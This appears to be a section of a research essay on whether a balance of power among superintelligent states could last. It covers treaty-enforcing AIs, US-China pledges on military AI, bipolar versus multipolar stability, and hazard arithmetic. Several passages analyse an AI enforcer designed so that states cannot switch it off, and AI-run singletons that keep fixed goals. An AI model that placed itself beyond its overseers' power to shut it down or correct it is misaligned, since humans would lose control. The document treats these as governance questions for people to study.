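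Digital copying makes it plausible that an institution could preserve its goals. Suppose it stores eleven copies of them, and each has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. If the copies fail independently and the institution repairs them every year by majority vote, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is less than one in two billion. But a hidden flaw in the original would be in all eleven copies, so the repairs would preserve it.

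A long-lasting enforcer could nearly eliminate the yearly risk of a balance of power collapsing, but it could also make a bad treaty permanent. If a treaty signed in 2040 divided the solar system unfairly or banned a technology that turned out to be essential, the parties might have no way to change it. To avoid this, they could let the treaty expire after a set period, such as fifty years, or allow changes whenever all of them agreed. But as an expiry date approached, each state would start preparing for the day when the treaty no longer restrained its rivals.

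### An enforcer that nobody can switch off

A treaty AI is of little use if a state that wants to cheat can switch it off. For the treaty to be stable, the AI has to be strong enough to stop any party that tries to leave or to disable the monitoring on its own territory. States would therefore have to give the AI so much military power that they could no longer defeat it. Mutually assured compute destruction tries to avoid this by leaving enforcement to the rival states, but they might hesitate to act.

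The enforcer doesn't necessarily have to be stronger than all the states combined. In a crude model, military power is a single quantity that two states and an enforcer divide among themselves.

| Each state's share | Enforcer's share | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | Stop a cheater only if the other state helps |
| 30% | 40% | Stop either state alone, but not both together |
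| 20% | 60% | Stop both states even if they act together |

The middle arrangement looks the most attractive. Neither state could leave the treaty on its own, but the two together could shut down the enforcer if it malfunctioned or if both wanted a different treaty. This would be harder to maintain with more states, because the designers would have to decide how many states must agree to overrule the enforcer. With five states, a pair of aggressors might escape the treaty if any two could overrule the enforcer, but one state could keep a dangerous enforcer running if all five had to agree.

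Nuclear weapons make both of the stronger arrangements difficult. To overpower a nuclear state, an enforcer would have to be able to disarm it, and secure retaliatory forces are meant to prevent that. The states would have to place their weapons under the enforcer's control or let it install a way to disable them. During the transfer they would give up the protection that had kept them safe from each other. They could do this gradually, for example by transferring 5 percent of their forces at a time, so that neither gained much by quitting partway. A nuclear power that refused to join would be a harder problem, since the others would have to tolerate its weapons, defend against them, or disarm it by force.

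Supporters of such an enforcer argue that it could be safer than it sounds because its job would be narrow. It would have to prevent wars between the major powers and stop anyone from building forbidden weapons or a more powerful superintelligence, but it wouldn't have to decide how people should live. A large group of trustworthy AIs with roughly human abilities might manage this if states agreed to stop before building superintelligence. If states already had superintelligences, a human-level enforcer would probably be too weak to control them, and the states would have to trust a much more capable system.

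The arrangements also differ in whether the world would still be multipolar. With a 10 percent share, the enforcer is an adviser and tiebreaker in an ordinary balance of power. With 60 percent, it is a singleton in military matters, even if governments keep their own laws, taxes and elections. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes control over things like taxation and territory, so a narrow enforcer might not fully meet it, but no state could stop the enforcer from expanding its role. An enforcer with 40 percent falls in between, because it can overrule any single government, but the governments can overrule it if they act together.

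A singleton that several states create by agreement would probably be better than one that a single state imposes by force, because each founder could refuse to join until the treaty protected its territory and gave it a fair share of the benefits. A state could bargain this way only while it could defend itself, so a balance of power that lasted a few decades might be valuable mainly because it gave several countries a say in what replaced it.

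### Promises that don't need an enforcer

Governments could start with weaker promises that require no new technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, or if they believed it was about to. Patell and Guest think this reassurance would serve the United States' own interests, because a frightened rival might start a preventive war.

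Patell and Guest distinguish costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees". A costly signal is an action that an aggressive state would lose too much by faking, or one that gives a state more to lose from later aggression. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise could damage the country's reputation. A foreclosure guarantee makes aggression very difficult or impossible, whatever the leaders later want.

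Costly signals face two problems with AI. First, as with treaties, the penalty for breaking a promise may be trivial to a country that has become much more powerful. Second, leaders change. If each new president has a 90 percent chance of keeping a predecessor's promise, the chance that six in a row will keep it is only about 53 percent. A rival might also expect great power to make even a well-meaning president more aggressive.

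Patell and Guest accept that these problems make it very hard to reassure a rival already certain that the United States will become dominant. Real rivals are less certain, so reassurance doesn't have to be complete. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese government. Beijing would then put the danger to its government at 15 percent. If it would attack only when the danger was above 10 percent, Washington could prevent a war by persuading Beijing that the chance of its using the advantage this way was 30 percent instead of 50, which would lower the danger to 9 percent.

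Possible measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, using hardware to keep AIs from having certain capabilities, and changing who can authorize a war. Rules for AI models could work somewhat like a program equilibrium if rivals could verify that the military used those models and that nobody could secretly change the rules. Without verification, the rules would be closer to an ordinary public promise.

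This kind of restraint would still be useful in a balance of power, where no state expects to dominate the others this year but each may fear a rival's next upgrade. All the states could make such promises together, so the leader would not be the only one asked to give something up.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

The United States and China have begun with promises that neither can verify. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name can be misleading, because the Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence".

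President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said they had also agreed to develop joint AI safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).

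China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer and quotes no agreement about military operations. In it, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. According to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

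As Bessent describes it, the promise is vague. A cyberattack on a power grid might or might not count as a major operation, and an officer who approves an AI's plan after thirty seconds is arguably involved. Neither government can see who makes decisions inside the other's command centers. The promise also doesn't limit competition over AI, which Bessent said would continue. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

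Even so, this is a sensible first promise, because a state with secure retaliatory forces loses little by waiting for a human decision and benefits if its rival waits too. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could start by agreeing on what counts as a major military operation.

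## How the number of states and the passage of time affect the balance

A lasting balance among states with their own superintelligences might have to hold for centuries and include many more governments than the two covered by a promise between Trump and Xi, which may not outlast their time in office.

### Whether two powers are safer than many

Political scientists call a world with two great powers "bipolar" and usually reserve "multipolar" for three or more. They have argued since the 1960s about which is more peaceful.

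Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argued that a balance between two powers is more stable than one among several. He was writing during the Cold War, when each superpower knew who its enemy was and responded quickly when that enemy moved. When there are several powers, a leader can hope, as Hitler did, that the others will fail to unite against him. Two superpowers are more likely to overreact, but Waltz thought this less dangerous than miscalculation, because at worst it costs money and perhaps leads to some limited wars. Superpowers also depend less on their allies than great powers did when there were several. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war or risk being left alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 the United States could punish Britain and France for attacking Egypt, because its safety didn't depend on them.

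Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, reached the opposite conclusion, that more powers make the system more stable. With more powers, an enemy on one issue can be an ally on another. Each power also has less attention for any single rival, so an arms race between two of them is less likely.

But more states also form more pairs that could fight. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* states, so two states form one pair and nine form 36. The total danger rises with *n* unless the danger within each pair falls fast enough to offset the extra pairs. Suppose two states alone would have a 0.1 percent chance of war each year, and that each of *n* states divides its attention equally among its *n* − 1 rivals. The table shows the yearly chance of at least one war under three assumptions.

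| States | Pairs | Attention makes no difference | Risk per pair falls with one side's attention | Risk per pair falls with both sides' attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| 9 | 36 | 3.5% | 0.45% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 190 | 17% | 1% | 0.05% |

More states make the world safer only in the last column, where a war requires two states to concentrate on each other. Superintelligence weakens this argument for more states, since it could watch nineteen rivals as closely as one. It might also weaken Waltz's argument by helping governments work out who would oppose them. Waltz (2000) adds that uncertainty about how strong states are multiplies as their number grows. Superintelligences could reduce that uncertainty by counting rivals' chips and factories, but they would still have to guess what nineteen rival superintelligences had secretly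 discovered.

The historical evidence supports parts of both views. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* studied the major powers from 1815 to 1965 and separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. Wars tended to be smaller when two states held most of the power. In the twentieth century, though not the nineteenth, there was more war when states were divided into two hostile blocs. On this evidence, the safest arrangement might be two dominant powers with many countries friendly to both.

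The Cold War is the most popular example of peace between two powers, but it was the first period in which the great powers had nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) argues that this makes comparisons with earlier periods unreliable. It also notes that several great powers kept a rough peace for almost a century after 1815. Waltz himself doubted that having only two powers was enough to explain the Cold War peace, and attributed much of it to nuclear weapons. If he was right, the number of states with superintelligence may matter less than whether each can still retaliate after an attack.

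### The problem of three

With three powers, any two can combine against the third. Motin's *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three ancient systems of this kind, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China. It counts central wars, intense conflicts that involve most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of some. The three systems had nine in 174 years, or one every 19 years, compared with one every 35 years in systems with two powers and one every 39 in systems with more than three. The second-strongest state started seven of the nine.

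Luck probably doesn't explain this result. If central wars came at random every 39 years on average, a 174-year period would include nine or more only about 4 percent of the time. But there are only three cases, and none of these states could destroy an enemy after losing a war. Motin also describes an argument by R. Harrison Wagner that three equal powers should be peaceful. If one attacks another, the third has to help the victim, because it would otherwise face a winner twice its size.

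Wagner's argument depends on the third power acting in time, and a superintelligent attack might be over in hours. Two states might also attack together. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and each of two rivals has an independent 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If only one rival attacks, the chance that at least one submarine survives is about 65 percent. If both attack and share what they find, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

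The Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* shows how the same problem affects warheads. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each deploy 1,550. The United States then equals each rival but has only half as many as both together. If it builds up to 3,100, the others have the same reason to expand, and nobody ever catches up. Retaliation also requires more warheads. Suppose a state needs 400 warheads to devastate one rival, and 400 of its 1,550 would survive a surprise attack. If the United States used all 400 against China, it would have none left to deter Russia. It would need 800 surviving warheads for both, which means deploying 3,100 at the same survival rate.

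A less threatening way to get 800 surviving warheads is to raise the share that survives from 26 to 52 percent, for example by keeping more submarines at sea. The National Interest's *America Must Prepare for the Coming Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* opposes matching both rivals combined, partly because the cost would weaken America's conventional forces. It argues that the arsenal only needs to survive an attack by one rival, retaliate, and still deter the other. Even 400 warheads per rival may be more than deterrence requires, if leaders would hesitate to risk losing two cities.

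A lot depends on how a state's two rivals treat each other. NSI's *Tri-polar Deterrence* considers existing theory adequate if they act independently or as a single alliance. The unsolved case is when one rival joins in only after the other has upset the status quo. This could be especially dangerous for states with superintelligence. A country that had repelled a cyberattack, but whose networks would be down for a day, might have more to fear from the state that had stayed out of the fight than from the attacker.

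Nuclear arms control already faces this problem. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. China is resisting a three-way treaty, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) lists its smaller arsenal among the issues. According to the Atlantic Council, Russia has long wanted agreements to take account of British and French weapons too, so there is also disagreement over whether to consider only three arsenals.

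Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November and signed a statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Eyal (2026) points out in *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race* that all three countries are still expanding and upgrading their arsenals.

Russia has an enormous nuclear arsenal but no AI close to the American or Chinese frontier. If the United States and China both built superintelligence, Russia might fear that either could soon disarm it. A crisis with a third country that had fallen behind in AI could therefore break the balance between the two leaders.

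### If smaller states build superintelligence too

A small country with a superintelligence is unlikely to overpower the United States or China, but it could start a crisis, release a pathogen or lose control of its AI. Each additional country adds to the risk of an accident, and the least careful may add more than all the others combined. An attacker would also be harder to identify among twenty suspects than between two.

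More holders could bring some benefits. A country with its own superintelligence would depend less on a powerful protector, which might loosen the hostile blocs that Wayman associates with war. Several medium-sized states could also tip the balance against an aggressor. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability*, a 1966 article, describes a disagreement about nuclear weapons between traditional theorists, who expected more powers to bring stability, and arms-control theorists, who saw each additional nuclear power as a threat. The arms-control view seems more convincing for superintelligence, because one reckless holder could harm everybody.

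How many states could stay in the balance depends on how long attacks and defenses take to prepare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this for AIs that act on their own, but the reasoning also applies to states. The leader can eliminate a follower if

attack time < lag + defense time

Suppose an attack takes twelve months to prepare and a defense takes four. To survive, a country then has to be less than eight months behind the leader. China, with its average lag of seven months, would barely survive, and a country a year behind would not. In this model, the leader attacks as soon as it can and the victim can't retaliate. A country that is too far behind might therefore still survive if it had a secure nuclear force, but otherwise it might last only as long as the leaders tolerated it.

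Restraint among the leaders could increase the number of states with the most advanced AI. If the United States and China stopped at a certain level, other countries would have time to reach it. The Hudson Institute similarly argues that a limit of 1,550 nuclear warheads might encourage India or Pakistan to try to match the largest nuclear powers, whereas a limit of around 6,000 would discourage them. The AI equivalent of the higher limit would be for the leaders to race further ahead, which would make loss of control more likely. Limiting other countries' supply of advanced chips would be safer, though those countries would want something in return.

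### How yearly risks add up

Even a small risk of collapse will almost certainly end the balance eventually if the risk never goes away. If the balance has a constant 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has even odds of lasting 69 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of lasting a thousand.

The result is very different if the hazard falls quickly. Suppose it starts at 1 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, to 0.95 percent, then about 0.90 percent, and so on. The hazards for all future years then add up to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and the chance that the balance lasts forever is about *e*^(−0.2), or 82 percent.

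| Yearly hazard | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by 5% a year | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by 1% a year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| 1/(100 + *t*) after *t* years | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Falls by 5% a year but returns to 1% every 20 years | 53% | 0.2% | 0% |

The fourth row shows that the balance can eventually fail even if the hazard never stops falling. The hazard starts at 1 percent and reaches 0.5 percent after a century, but it falls so slowly that the hazards add up to infinity. In the last row, a new danger arrives every twenty years and undoes the progress made since the previous one.

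Nobody knows the true hazard, and this uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than it would be if the hazard were known to equal its average. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the hazard is always 2 percent a year and a 50 percent chance that it is always 0.01 percent. The average is about 1 percent, but the chance of lasting a thousand years is 45 percent, nearly all of which comes from the 0.01 percent case. The chance of indefinite survival therefore depends more on whether an extremely stable balance is possible than on whether a typical one would last fifty years or a hundred.

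### What would make the hazard fall or rise

Hardening would reduce the hazard if states kept several unrelated means of retaliation. Habit might also help, because governments that had survived several crises would understand one another's warnings better, and generations of officials would have built their careers on keeping the peace. But habit can turn into complacency, and it offers little protection against a new weapon.

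Treaties could reduce the hazard much further, especially if AIs enforced them. Even an ordinary treaty could help by limiting the most dangerous research, so that fewer new weapons push the risk back up. Such a limit may be the most important thing for states to agree on, because defenses need time to catch up with each new weapon.

Superintelligence could shorten that time. If the danger comes mainly from new inventions, and a century's worth of them arrives in a decade, then a hazard of 1 percent a year becomes almost 10 percent. The balance would have even odds of lasting about seven years. But the number of dangerous weapons left to invent may be limited. If twenty breakthroughs each carried a 5 percent chance of ending the balance, it would have a 36 percent chance of surviving all of them, and afterward the hazard might be very low.

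Expansion into space could raise or lower the hazard. It would probably raise it at first, because a lead of a few months might decide who got most of the unclaimed energy and materials. Inspectors would also find it much harder to search the asteroid belt for hidden weapons factories than to search a country, and a state could disguise an effort to aim an asteroid at Earth as a mining project.

If the rivals later settled other stars, distance might protect them from one another. A country with settlements around several stars would be nearly impossible to destroy in one attack. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, a weapon would need more than forty years to reach the nearest star, and the target could spend those years improving its defenses. But a government four light-years from its colony would wait eight years for a reply to any order, so colonies might become independent powers,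 and the two rivals that left Earth could become hundreds. A war among them might never end the whole system of powers, but it could kill billions of people.

### Whether one power must eventually win

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. Surveillance and communication technology might let a single authority complete the trend.

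Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be permanent, so it may be harder to end than a balance. Suppose a balance has a 1 percent chance each year of giving way to a singleton, and a singleton has a 0.01 percent chance each year of breaking up. In the long run, the world would spend about 99 percent of its time under a singleton. If both chances were 1 percent, it would spend only half. Past empires did break up, but a singleton run by AIs with exact copies of their original goals might not.

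A second argument is that permanent rivalry would require the same favorable outcome over and over. Hostile powers would keep pointing weapons at one another as they spread through space and their AIs became far more intelligent than any that now seem possible. In every generation, either no side would gain a decisive advantage, or the side that gained one would choose not to use it. This isn't impossible, but a single war, merger or treaty with overwhelming power to enforce it would be enough to end the rivalry.

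This is a strong argument against an endless arms race but a weaker one against an endless balance. If technology reached its limits and the trailing states caught up, there might be no further advances that would let one state pull ahead. The rivals might also stop being hostile. France and Germany are still separate states, but hardly anyone worries that one will conquer the other.

States seem to consolidate over time. Around 1648 the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states, and about seven states now cover the same territory. Deutsch and Singer cited a similar decline in Italy, from 70 or 80 city-states in 1300 to ten in 1527. They concluded that systems with many powers eventually destroy themselves, although more slowly than tight two-power systems. They hoped the extra time would let humanity find a more dependable basis for order.

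But having fewer states is different from having only one. No ruler has united Europe since 1648, despite several attempts. The number of states worldwide has also grown greatly since 1945, as colonies became independent. Outside politics, many species of plankton have long coexisted while competing for the same few nutrients. These examples show that competition doesn't always leave a single winner, though none of the competitors could redesign itself or learn to disarm all the others at once.

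The AI researcher Richard Ngo suspects that a unipolar future may seem natural only because centralized solutions are easier to imagine. One authority preventing every war is much easier to picture than thousands of separate agreements, alliances and defenses that together have the same effect. Ngo's suspicion doesn't show that such an arrangement would last, but it is a good reason not to treat our failure to imagine one as strong evidence against it.

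### Why Russell's forecast failed

The philosopher Bertrand Russell similarly predicted around 1950 that, unless something quite unforeseen happened, by the end of the century humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or united under a world government. None of these had happened by 2000.

One explanation is that weapons changed more slowly than Russell expected. Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles remained the most powerful weapons, and nobody built a reliable defense against them. Leaders had time to learn that neither side could win a nuclear war. If this is why the forecast failed, its failure offers little reassurance now, because superintelligence could bring back the rapid change that Russell feared.

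The other explanation is that Russell misunderstood the weapons that already existed. He expected an atomic war once the Soviet Union had enough bombs, even without a further breakthrough. Weapons then became up to a thousand times more powerful, and the peace still held. Mutual vulnerability was more stable than he thought, and governments cooperated in ways he hadn't foreseen, such as by signing a treaty to limit missile defenses.

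Both explanations are probably partly right. Deterrence survived a huge increase in the power of bombs, but that increase mostly made retaliation more destructive. There has never been a comparable improvement in finding submarines or intercepting missiles, which could make retaliation impossible.

The United States was far from being a world government in 2000, though some people defend Russell by pointing out that it had no serious rival then. Russia and China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and American dominance faded within a few decades.

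Luck may have played a part too. One of Russell's defenders puts the true chance of nuclear war or an effective world government by 2000 at about 50 percent, which implies a hazard of about 1.4 percent a year. If Russell was 90 percent confident, he was implying about 4.6 percent a year. At that rate, the world would have had only a 3 percent chance of getting from 1951 to 2026 without either outcome. The chance would have been 47 percent at a hazard of 1 percent a year, and 93 percent at 0.1 percent. The long peace is therefore strong evidence against Russell's implied hazard, but it does little to help distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent, a difference that matters greatly over a thousand years.

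### What forecasters say about superintelligence

Published probabilities for superintelligent rivals are individual judgments based on much less history than Russell had. The AI Futures Project gives a 40 percent chance to futures in which the United States and China race at nearly full speed while trying to slow each other down, and a 30 percent chance to an even worse outcome. Its stories about the first group end in a war or a coup that removes one of the rivals.

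*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gets its 25 percent estimate for a multipolar outcome by multiplying two probabilities. The author thinks the leading project has a one-third chance of seeking a multipolar arrangement, and that such an attempt has a three-quarters chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The author gives the project a two-thirds chance of seeking dominance instead, but gives that attempt only a one-quarter chance of avoiding catastrophe because it involves more haste and secrecy, so the estimate for dominance is about 17 percent.

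If the world avoids catastrophe, the author puts the chance of a multipolar outcome at 60 percent and a unipolar one at 40 percent. These estimates depend heavily on which outcome the leading project seeks. If it were equally likely to seek either, the same method would give a 37.5 percent chance of a multipolar world, 12.5 percent of a unipolar one and 50 percent of catastrophe.
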